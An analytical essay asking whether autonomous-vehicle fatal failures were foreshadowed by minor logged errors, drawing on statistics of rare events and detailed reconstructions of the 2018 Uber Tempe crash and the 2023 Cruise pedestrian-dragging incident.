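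Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator of the unseen share can keep its proportional error small for every possible distribution, however much data it has. Some pairs of distributions sometimes produce identical samples even though the unseen share is 1.4 times as large in one as in the other. Good-Turing is reliable even in proportional terms when the frequencies of the kinds follow a power law, a common form of heavy tail. A high estimate is therefore fairly good evidence of a heavy tail. A low estimate is good evidence that new kinds will be a small share of events, but weak evidence that they will be a small share of deaths.

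Böhme's upper bound has a similar weakness. If no test has yet exposed an error, the first one to do so will count as a new species, so the chance of exposing an error can't exceed the chance of finding a new species. For the log of 400 events, this would cap the chance that the next event is an unprecedented severe crash at 15%, which is correct but far too loose to be useful.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the method to situations that a training set covers only thinly, and includes a version that weights each situation by its consequences. The weighted version is the right measure for severe crashes, but somebody has to supply the weights for situations the system has never encountered.

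Their experiments also show how much the result depends on the sorting. They first sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people into 14 states by activity. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The thinly covered share grew as the states became narrower. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. A crash log would develop a heavy tail in the same way if investigators described each crash in more detail, which is another reason to set the categories first.

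These estimates also assume that the events are independent and come from one unchanging source, which Böhme admits is often unrealistic. Driving fleets routinely violate both assumptions. A software update can remove old errors and add new ones, a move to another city changes what triggers errors, and one badly marked construction site may cause ten near-identical events in a week.

### What event-free miles prove

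When an event has never happened, statisticians use the rule of three to limit how common it could be. If it has not occurred in *m* miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*m*. With a true rate *r*, the chance of seeing no events in that distance is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. If the rate were higher, we would probably have seen at least one event.

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, applied this kind of calculation to driving. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their finding that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills fewer than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Koopman's figure of a billion miles comes from similar reasoning. He assumed a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles and recommended testing for three to ten times that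 distance. Three times is enough only if no mishap occurs, and a single mishap raises the required distance by more than half.

For the two-cause fleet, 10 million miles without an event from cause B would show only that B occurs less than 0.3 times per million miles, a limit 30 times the true rate. In Koopman's second world, a company would have to drive 300 billion miles without encountering a particular kind of surprise to show that it occurs less than once per 100 billion miles. Americans together drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, by RAND's figure, so the whole country would need more than a month to drive that far.

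The rule is more useful for totals than for causes. A count of deaths or serious injuries includes those from causes that nobody has identified, so we can measure how safe a fleet has been even if the tail is heavy. Waymo's 271 million miles were not event-free, but they are enough for direct comparisons. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's comparison with human drivers, and Loupia gives the company's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes over the same distance. If these figures are right, the combined risk from all causes, including rare ones, has been low on the roads where Waymo drives. The figures don't show whether minor events of the same kind preceded the serious crashes that did happen.

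The recorded miles also come from a series of software versions. On the strictest view, each update creates a new system and resets the mileage to zero. That seems too strict for a small change, but a company that replaces its whole driving network can't simply count the old network's clean miles toward the new one's record.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as hard to count. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the real obstacle is the difficulty of learning from them, not the shape of any tail. They define the curse of rarity as a situation in which dangerous events are so rare, and the variables so many, that most of the data contain very little information about those events.

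Their mathematics concerns training. At each step, the training procedure takes a batch of examples, works out how each would change the network's numbers, and applies the average change. If a share *ρ* of the examples is safety-critical and the changes from the rest cancel out on average, the ordinary examples contribute nothing useful but still add noise. If individual changes are also about equally large in both groups, the variance of the average is at least 1/*ρ* times what it would be with the ordinary examples' changes set to zero. When one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

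Liu and Feng acknowledge that the two conditions are idealizations, and a network surely learns something about dangerous driving from ordinary driving. The direction of the effect is still plausible. The effect also gets worse as cars become safer, because their software has fewer dangerous events to learn from.

A sequence of errors is rarer still. Liu and Feng point out that misclassifying an object in one frame may not matter, but doing so in several consecutive frames can be dangerous. They write that existing methods for unbalanced data cope with ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often involves ratios above a million to 1. The company's logs could contain many single-frame errors even if the full sequence had never occurred. By the tests used here, only the persistence of the error would be new.

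An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), recommends including near-misses among the critical examples, because a network must learn from successful responses as well as crashes. Minor events are therefore useful for training even if they are poor predictors.

Whether the distribution has a long tail matters for the question of precedent. Liu and Feng say it "is not essential", which may be right for training but is wrong here. Koopman's two worlds both have one surprise per million miles, and the curse of rarity applies equally to both. Yet a billion miles of records would cover practically every later failure in one world and 1% of them in the other.

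### Has anyone measured the tail?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the causes of driving failures have a heavy tail, and the people most worried about one have been fairly open about this. Koopman's 2018 slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and in 2026 he still wrote only that the distribution "might be" too heavy for companies to catch enough rare events. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes driving conditions as "long- and potentially even heavy-tailed". Liu and Feng complain that people discuss the long tail in a "handwaving manner", without a formal definition.

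Some published measurements are relevant to this question but don't answer it. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) cites work in which Waymo researchers picked 11 kinds of rare scenario from 6.4 million miles of driving, including flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control. Together they made up 0.03% of the data. This confirms that odd events are rare, but 11 kinds don't amount to a heavy tail, and their share of the data doesn't measure their share of the risk. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a power law describes the random variation in how both people and automated systems drive, particularly at the extremes. This is a heavy tail in the sizes of deviations, which a single cause could produce.

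A heavy tail of rare situations on the road also would not show that a record of minor events misses much. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that a rare case isn't always a difficult one, even if the developers never saw it. For example, a car that has never encountered a pedestrian in an animal costume may still brake for one. How much the record can miss depends on the variety of situations that the software gets wrong and that need separate repairs, which could be much smaller than the variety of situations on the road.

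A company could settle the question by sorting all its logged failures by the repair rule, using categories fixed in advance, and plotting the number of different kinds found against miles driven. The curve would flatten as the company ran out of new kinds if there were few, but would keep climbing almost in a straight line if there were very many. The company could also check whether its total failure rate falls after it has repaired every kind it knows, since in Koopman's second world the rate would hardly move.

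To test the novelty thesis, the company would also need to compare how often rare and common kinds of failure are severe. If kinds that have appeared only once are severe much more often than common kinds, the fleet resembles the one with causes A and B, and its minor events are a poor guide to its worst failures. If both are severe equally often, rare causes produce new failures at every level of severity, and the worst failures are no more likely to be new than minor ones. Severe crashes are few, so a reliable comparison might require several companies to pool their logs.

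The first check needs only a few hundred surprises. At Koopman's assumed rate of one surprise per million miles, a fleet with Waymo's 271 million miles would have met about 271. If there were 100 equally common kinds of surprise, about 18 of the 271 would be the only ones of their kind, compared with about 270 if there were 100,000 kinds. Even a rough sorting by kind could distinguish these two cases, but the federal reports are too incomplete for it, so it would have to use the companies' own logs.

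## Was the 2018 Tempe death caused by an error that minor crashes had not shown?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The crash is unusually useful for comparing the two theses because Uber gave investigators the labels and predictions its software produced in the last six seconds before the crash, along with records of the fleet's earlier crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published an account of both.

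### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from left to right, as seen from the car, at a place without a crosswalk. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 mph. The timeline in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives these labels and predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
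| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

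The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, the operator took the wheel almost at the moment of the collision, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

### Why the changing labels were dangerous

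Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It couldn't calculate a speed from a single position, so right after most label changes it predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 meters per second, she would have moved more than five meters toward the car's path in four seconds, but the software repeatedly discarded the positions it needed to detect that movement.

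The label "other" caused a further problem because the software assigned no goal to objects with this label, treated them as static, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could use their measured speed to predict a crossing if it kept labeling them as pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the car could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contradicts this. The software could identify pedestrians, but it did not assume that they might jaywalk.

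A steady label alone might not have saved Herzberg. The label stayed on "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave the software about a second of new tracking history. It still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, apparently because it gave the goal more weight than her observed movement. The changing labels were therefore dangerous in combination with the rules about history and goals. Going by NTSB's description, engineers had written those rules and could change them permanently, whereas the unsteady labels probably came from learned classifiers.

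On a system safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin argued that a decent hazard analysis would have flagged both the Uber system's lack of a category for jaywalkers and its loss of tracking history. In a reply, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, Driscoll (2019) asked why developers were so preoccupied with classifying obstacles, when a car mostly needs to know whether hitting something would be harmful.

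### A second without brakes

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression." It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision would require braking above 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers.

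If the danger remained after one second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car kept approaching the obstacle during the delay, so if braking within the limits could not prevent a collision at the start, it could not do so at the end either, unless the obstacle moved away or had never existed.

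The jerk limit also mattered. At 45 mph, a car that keeps to both limits needs about 42 meters to stop, or roughly two seconds of travel. When Uber's software recognized the emergency, the car had about 22 meters left. If it had started braking at once but kept to the jerk limit, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. (These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes themselves.)

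### Would other software have avoided the crash?

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the standard system on. According to the NTSB, the car would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 variations and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably optimistic. Still, Uber's software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds later than the Volvo system would have begun braking, which suggests that even late recognition need not have been fatal.

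Uber ran a simulation using the sensor data from the crash and its software from September 2018. The new version labeled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking with more than four seconds left. By then Uber had removed action suppression and changed the software to account for jaywalking and to keep an object's history when its label changed.

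The simulation doesn't show which of these repairs mattered, because the new version contained other changes too. It also barely tested the repair to the tracking history, since the software now recognized Herzberg early and her label didn't keep switching.

### What the earlier crashes had shown

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33, another vehicle struck the Uber, 25 times from behind and eight times by sideswiping it. In two, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped test car. In one of the remaining two, the Uber hit a bent bollard that stuck out of a bicycle lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

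The bollard crash is the only clear candidate for a similar error, but it is a weak one because a bollard doesn't move. Keeping its tracking history or predicting that it might cross the road would have made no difference. Under the repair rule, none of the 37 events was the same failure as the one that killed Herzberg, as far as NTSB's short descriptions show. Some of the rear-end crashes may have followed needless braking by the Uber. That would have given the company another reason to hold back braking, even though the car would then react later to real hazards. But NTSB doesn't say in its descriptions why the following drivers failed to stop.

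Uber recorded more than crashes. Operators used a tablet to tag odd behavior by the software, and after taking control they could mark the takeover as critical or routine. The New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to get its Arizona cars to average 13 miles between takeovers. The Information reported that, days before Herzberg's death, a manager had warned executives about frequent damage to the cars.

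Jaywalkers were also familiar. NTSB's report says operators met them "routinely" in its factual section, but "occasionally" in its analysis. Uber trained its operators for them with motorized dummies on a closed course. Its cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop.

The answers to the four questions therefore depend heavily on which record we use:

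| Question | In the list of 37 crashes and incidents | In Uber's complete logs |
|---|---|---|
| Was the trigger on record? | No | Very probably, in takeovers for jaywalkers |
| Was the error on record? | No | Almost certainly in the raw data, perhaps never as an event |
| Was their combination on record? | No | Probably, but no published search confirms it |
| Was only the exposure different? | No | Unknown |

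Judged by the crash reports alone, Tempe strongly supports the view that the worst failures are new. None of the 37 reports shows how the software lost track of a person, though they reveal a lot about how other drivers run into cautious cars. The complete logs would probably show earlier cases of the same error. The software reset an object's history every time its label changed, so this must have happened often. Most of the time the reset would have done no visible harm, because the object stayed in its lane, the software recovered in time, or an operator braked.

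The error would have been easy to overlook, because although the software recorded its labels, nobody had to treat a change of label as an incident. It is debatable whether such a change belongs in the record of minor events, since almost any failure would look familiar if the record included every internal slip. A more useful precedent would be a takeover in which an operator braked for a jaywalker whom the software had been relabeling. If Uber's logs contained one, the Tempe death would be almost purely a larger version of a minor error, with the main difference that nobody was watching the road in Tempe.

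### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system while visually distracted by a cell phone throughout the trip. It said that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their growing complacency, all stemming from an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's drug-impaired crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed, according to the NTSB. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as *What's my role?* (2024) notes.

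The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact. This doesn't settle whether the software's error was new, but it helps explain why earlier crashes hadn't revealed it. Test operators catch errors before they cause crashes, just as drivers do with driver assistance. If attentive operators had been catching similar errors for 18 months, the crash record would have looked just as clean as it did.

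The human failure had clear precedents. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, and it fired nine of them. During the fatal trip, the operator looked down toward the phone's likely position for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash, when the car was on its first loop through the section of road where the crash later happened. An onboard camera filmed the glance, but Uber rarely reviewed such video.

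Uber had also removed a safeguard. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reports that the company went from two safety operators per car to one less than five months before the crash. The human part of the failure therefore fits well with the view that the worst failures are larger versions of minor errors, though it remains uncertain whether the software part does.

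### How often do labels switch?

The best published figures on label changes in ordinary driving come from another company's cars. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, examined 1,118 hours of data that Lyft collected in Palo Alto. The most probable label changed at least once for 2.1% of tracked road users and objects. Most of the changes were between "unknown" and a known class, much like the switches between "other" and "vehicle" in Tempe. Another 14,500 objects were relabeled from one known class to another, including a car in the middle of an intersection that was relabeled as a pedestrian and a pedestrian right beside the test car who was relabeled as a car.

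If Uber's cars relabeled objects at the same rate and tracked just 100 of them per loop, 50,000 loops would have produced about 100,000 objects with changing labels. The systems differed, so this estimate is rough, but the number would be near zero only if Uber's classifier almost never changed a label, so label switching was very probably routine in Uber's fleet.

Ivanovic and colleagues tried to correct the wrong labels by taking the majority label over half a second, but this fixed only 1–3% of the cases because most of the wrong labels lasted too long. A longer window would remove more of them, but it would also delay the correct label when an object first came into view.

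Most prediction software receives only the most probable label for each object, so an object that is 51% likely to be a car and 49% likely to be a pedestrian counts as a car, and a small shift in the evidence reverses the label. Ivanovic and colleagues instead gave the prediction network all the probabilities. On a new set of recordings from Tokyo, chosen because the labels were much less certain, the average error in predicted position over three seconds was 0.65 meters, compared with 0.75 meters for an earlier method that assumed perfect labels. Passing on the probabilities made little difference on Lyft's data, where the classifier almost always gave one label a probability near 100%, even when its labels were switching.

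### Measuring the instability

The usual tests of perception software can miss this problem because they score each frame separately. Citing Tempe as a motivation, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues developed a formal language for rules that span several frames in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022). One rule requires the software to classify a new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. In an example from a public driving dataset, a detector broke the rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian within three frames, a fraction of a second. Developers can relax the rule, for instance by requiring the correct class in four frames out of five.

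Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, proposed a single score instead. Their Stability Index compares an object's detections in two consecutive frames, after correcting for its real movement:

SI = SI_c × (SI_l + SI_e + SI_h) / 3

The four terms measure how steady the detector's confidence (*c*) and the box's location (*l*), extent (*e*) and heading (*h*) are. Tests of well-known detectors on Waymo's public data showed no evident correlation between stability and the standard accuracy scores. A good tracker can also hide the instability of the detector that feeds it. Training a detector to make consistent errors across frames raised its stability score for vehicles from 80.52 to 86.00 out of 100. But the formula has no term for the object's label, so it wouldn't directly measure the label changes that occurred in Tempe.

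Measurements of label stability are still scattered across different fields, and the broadest counts pixels. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that between 16% and 29% of pixels in drone footage changed label from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the method. The drone's movement caused some of these changes, but correcting for it in one method reduced the average across five scenes only from 30% to 26%. These figures don't apply to cars, which use different sensors and track whole objects, but they show that the instability isn't limited to one company's software.

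For whole objects, the natural measure is the label flip rate, the share of consecutive frames in which an object's label changes. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), a study of animal videos, lists it as a measure missing from its evaluation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) measures how consistently traffic signs seen from a moving vehicle are labeled over time, but it scores the labels after smoothing. Scoring them at that stage is reasonable for judging the finished product, but it hides how unstable the original labels were.

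Counting the road users that a system labels correctly most of the time can hide the same problem. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports that a roadside system gave 47 of 48 road users the right label for most of the time it tracked them. The label of at least one still passed through several classes as the system's estimate of its size grew. A person whose label is right 60% of the time would count as correctly labeled, but a system with a rule like Uber's could still discard that person's tracking history every few frames.

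### What newer trackers do about it

The most direct repair is to keep an object's history whatever its label, as Uber did. Recent trackers differ in how much they use the label. *Easy-Poly* (Zhang and Lin, 2025) uses it when matching new detections to existing tracks, and keeps tracks for longer so that a brief gap doesn't end them. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) sets the expected randomness of motion separately for each class of object, since a pedestrian can change direction more abruptly than a truck. Both methods improved on earlier trackers. *CANMOT* greatly reduced identity switches, in which the software confuses one object with another, but its estimates remained far too confident.

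Relying on an object's class works well when the label is right, but if the label switches, the tracker may apply the wrong motion settings or fail to match the object to its earlier detections. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*NOVA*, 2026) designed a tracker for labels that change from frame to frame. It uses a small language model to judge whether a new detection continues an existing track, based largely on shape and movement. For unfamiliar kinds of object, they hid the name during training so that the model couldn't rely on it. On a standard driving dataset, the tracking score for unfamiliar objects rose from 2.2% to 22.4%, while the score for familiar ones fell from 52.3% to 48.9%. Even the improved score is low, so tracking objects that the software can't name remains difficult.

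Another option is to rely less on classifying objects. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts which are filled. This is close to Driscoll's idea of avoiding anything solid, but these predictions can also flicker from one frame to the next. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) presents an add-on that reduces the flicker and a way to measure the remaining flicker separately for moving and static objects.

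### Has anyone traced another fatal crash to label switching?

Investigators do not seem to have publicly attributed any other fatal crash to classification instability. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reviews the Uber crash, several Tesla Autopilot crashes and the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, and mentions repeated misclassification only for Uber. The Cruise car also classified and tracked the pedestrian intermittently in the last two seconds before impact, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), but the pedestrian survived.

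*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes the nearest parallel in other software, a failure in a simulated test of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost the detection for a few frames and planned a new path as if the road were clear. It detected the pedestrian again too late to avoid a collision. The pedestrian's label didn't switch, but a brief interruption in perception again made the system lose something it had already detected.

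The lack of other known cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Investigators could identify the problem in Tempe because Uber's software stored its label for the pedestrian at each moment and the company handed over the data. The public record for most crashes involving driver assistance is less detailed. An end-to-end network might leave no labels to check.

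## Was the 2023 San Francisco pedestrian dragging a new kind of failure?

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi, which had nobody on board, hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

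As in Tempe, the car's stored data show what the software did almost moment by moment. In San Francisco, though, the software failed twice, once before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian and once afterwards, for different reasons. One failure could be familiar and the other new, so each needs its own comparison with the earlier record.

Most of the evidence comes from a Cruise filing (2024) that contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and that Cruise blacked out so much of the analysis that readers can't learn how many cameras the car had. Koopman, who combined the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, advises readers to assume the reports present the picture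 most favorable to Cruise. The findings that count against Cruise are therefore probably the most reliable.

### Before the impact

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light changed, both accelerated toward the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. The woman stepped into the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

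| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 | She lands about 21 feet ahead of the robotaxi | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
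| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |

The robotaxi's software correctly identified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her. It compared each of their predicted paths with the robotaxi's own planned path. According to Exponent, the two predictions became consistent with a collision almost two seconds before the Nissan reached her, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them.

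About a second after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software stopped tracking her consistently and labeled her only intermittently, somewhat like the changing labels in Tempe. It eventually braked because something it couldn't identify was in the road ahead.

Exponent's figures show that the Cruise robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely if its software had requested full braking the instant she landed in its lane. No real system reacts instantly, but this one took more than half a second, so the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before hitting her. Cruise wrote in a blog post about the reports that its car "unavoidably struck her," but the collision was unavoidable only because the car reacted late.

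Exponent's figures also imply that the brakes took about 0.2 seconds to respond and then slowed the car at roughly 7 m/s². On that basis, a brake command half a second before the robotaxi hit her would have reduced the impact speed to about 13 mph. A command at the moment the Nissan hit her would have stopped the robotaxi more than 50 feet short of her. Exponent still concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with these distances.

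Exponent's conclusion that a human driver would also have braked too late is more convincing. At night, people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard, and braking would have taken more than another second, but a human would have had only 2.9 seconds in all. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. He says Exponent accepts the robotaxi's acceleration toward a pedestrian because the robotaxi's predictions were so good, then excuses its late braking because a human would have been late too.

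He also thinks the acceleration may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take care and slow down. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The acceleration left the robotaxi less time to react, but nobody would have had a reason to log it as an incident if the Nissan had stopped.

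### How the car chose to pull over

Cruise designed its cars with two main responses to a collision. They were supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a serious collision, and to move to the outermost lane after a milder one, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash.

The choice depended on what the car had hit and where. When the readings from its sensors crossed a threshold, the software registered a collision and sorted the object into one of two groups: vehicles and other large objects, or people and other small objects. It then estimated whether the impact was at the front, the rear, the left or the right. Both results helped determine how severe it judged the collision to be, and so how the car responded. (Cruise blacked out the exact rules.)

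The software located an impact by looking up where it had last tracked the object. The car's body blocks its lidars' view close to the bumper, so just before the impact they detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. As a result, the software wrongly placed her beside the car, classed the crash as a side collision and triggered the milder response. Exponent considers this the root cause of the dragging.

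The software labeled her only intermittently, but that made no difference at this stage because it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Even perfect pedestrian recognition would not have prevented the dragging if the software still got her position wrong.

The robotaxi's map also contained an error. The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so it would not have needed to move even after a side collision. But the map mislabeled the edge of the lane, and the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, despite misjudging the impact.

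The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise's remote staff connected within roughly five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. One of them later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps." Koopman argues that a car that has just hit what might be a person should need a human's permission before it moves.

The car reached 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Her leg was under the left rear wheel, which turned at a different speed from the others, and a diagnostic program wrongly diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. That triggered a stop 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later. Without the false diagnosis, it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

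### Was either failure already on record?

NHTSA opened an investigation two weeks after the crash to find out whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It already had reports of two pedestrian crashes, including this one, and of two cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, describes 2,759 reports that Cruise identified as relevant to avoiding pedestrians or to its cars' behavior after a collision. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of the conflicts ended in a collision, three of which caused an injury.

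Cruise had called the October crash its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA gives no dates for the three injury crashes. Its count is consistent with Cruise's claim only if the others happened later or Cruise was using a narrower definition.

Neither NHTSA nor Cruise mentions an earlier collision after which a car wrongly pulled over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers recall 23E-086 and all 950 copies of the driverless software, calls the crash a "singular incident" but doesn't state outright that there had been no others. Cruise was more explicit in an earlier recall, over its cars' mistaken predictions for articulated vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) for that recall states that "no other collisions have occurred as a result of this issue."

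| Question | Before the impact | After the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Was the trigger on record? | Partly: pedestrian conflicts were common, but there is no published case of another car throwing someone into a Cruise car's path | No published case |
| Was the error on record? | Very probably, in the raw data | Unknown |
| Was their combination on record? | Probably not | No published case |
| Was only the exposure different? | No | No |

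Whether the failure before the impact was new depends on which mistake we examine. The car lost track of a person in midair and braked late for her, and the trigger for that was probably new. The car also failed to consider that two other road users might collide, though cars and pedestrians come close to hitting each other all the time in a city. If the software ignored that possibility by design, it must have made the same mistake on many trips. The mistake would have done no harm when the two missed each other, and a log of the Cruise car's own near-misses would have left out these events because the car wasn't involved.

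After the dragging, Cruise updated its collision-detection software and reported that the new version would have kept the car stationary on October 2. Under the repair rule, an earlier collision counts as the same failure if the update would also have kept the car from pulling over afterward. The best candidates would be harmless collisions with low objects, such as a fallen scooter or a bag of trash, because the software treated these as possible people too. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its historical driving data and simulating comparable situations, so it may know whether any such collisions occurred, but it has published only its estimate of the risk.

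Until someone publishes such a case, the dragging is stronger evidence than the Tempe crash that the worst failures are new. Uber's software must have discarded tracking histories constantly, but Cruise's software could misjudge where an impact occurred only when there was one, which was rare.

Even a complete log might have been wrong about such an event. Cruise's incident team initially recorded the October 2 crash, the worst in the company's history, as a "Sev-1," the category for minor collisions. The team took almost two hours to upgrade it.

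### How often would it have happened again?

Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would have had a 61% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision (e⁻⁰·⁵), and at the lower rate the chance would have been 95%. A clean record up to October 1 was almost no evidence that the fault was absent.

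Even this low rate would have been serious in a large fleet. If every car in the United States had the same fault, there would be roughly 30,000 to 300,000 of these collisions a year, based on about 3 trillion miles of driving. A fleet with the fault that drove Waymo's 271 million miles would have between three and 27. The estimate is best treated as a rough order of magnitude, because it spans a factor of ten and Cruise has not explained how much of it came from real driving and how much from simulation.

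### Was the scenario an "insane hypothetical"?

Cruise's staff thought that nobody could reasonably have expected the car to cope, and said so in messages to each other after meeting the California DMV on October 3. The blogger Dan Luu gives the context in his notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. One employee complained that it was "a little unrealistic" of the officials to expect a car to predict that another driver would hit someone, and brake. Cruise's vice president of global government affairs replied that the officials "tend to ask insane hypotheticals," and the deputy general counsel agreed.

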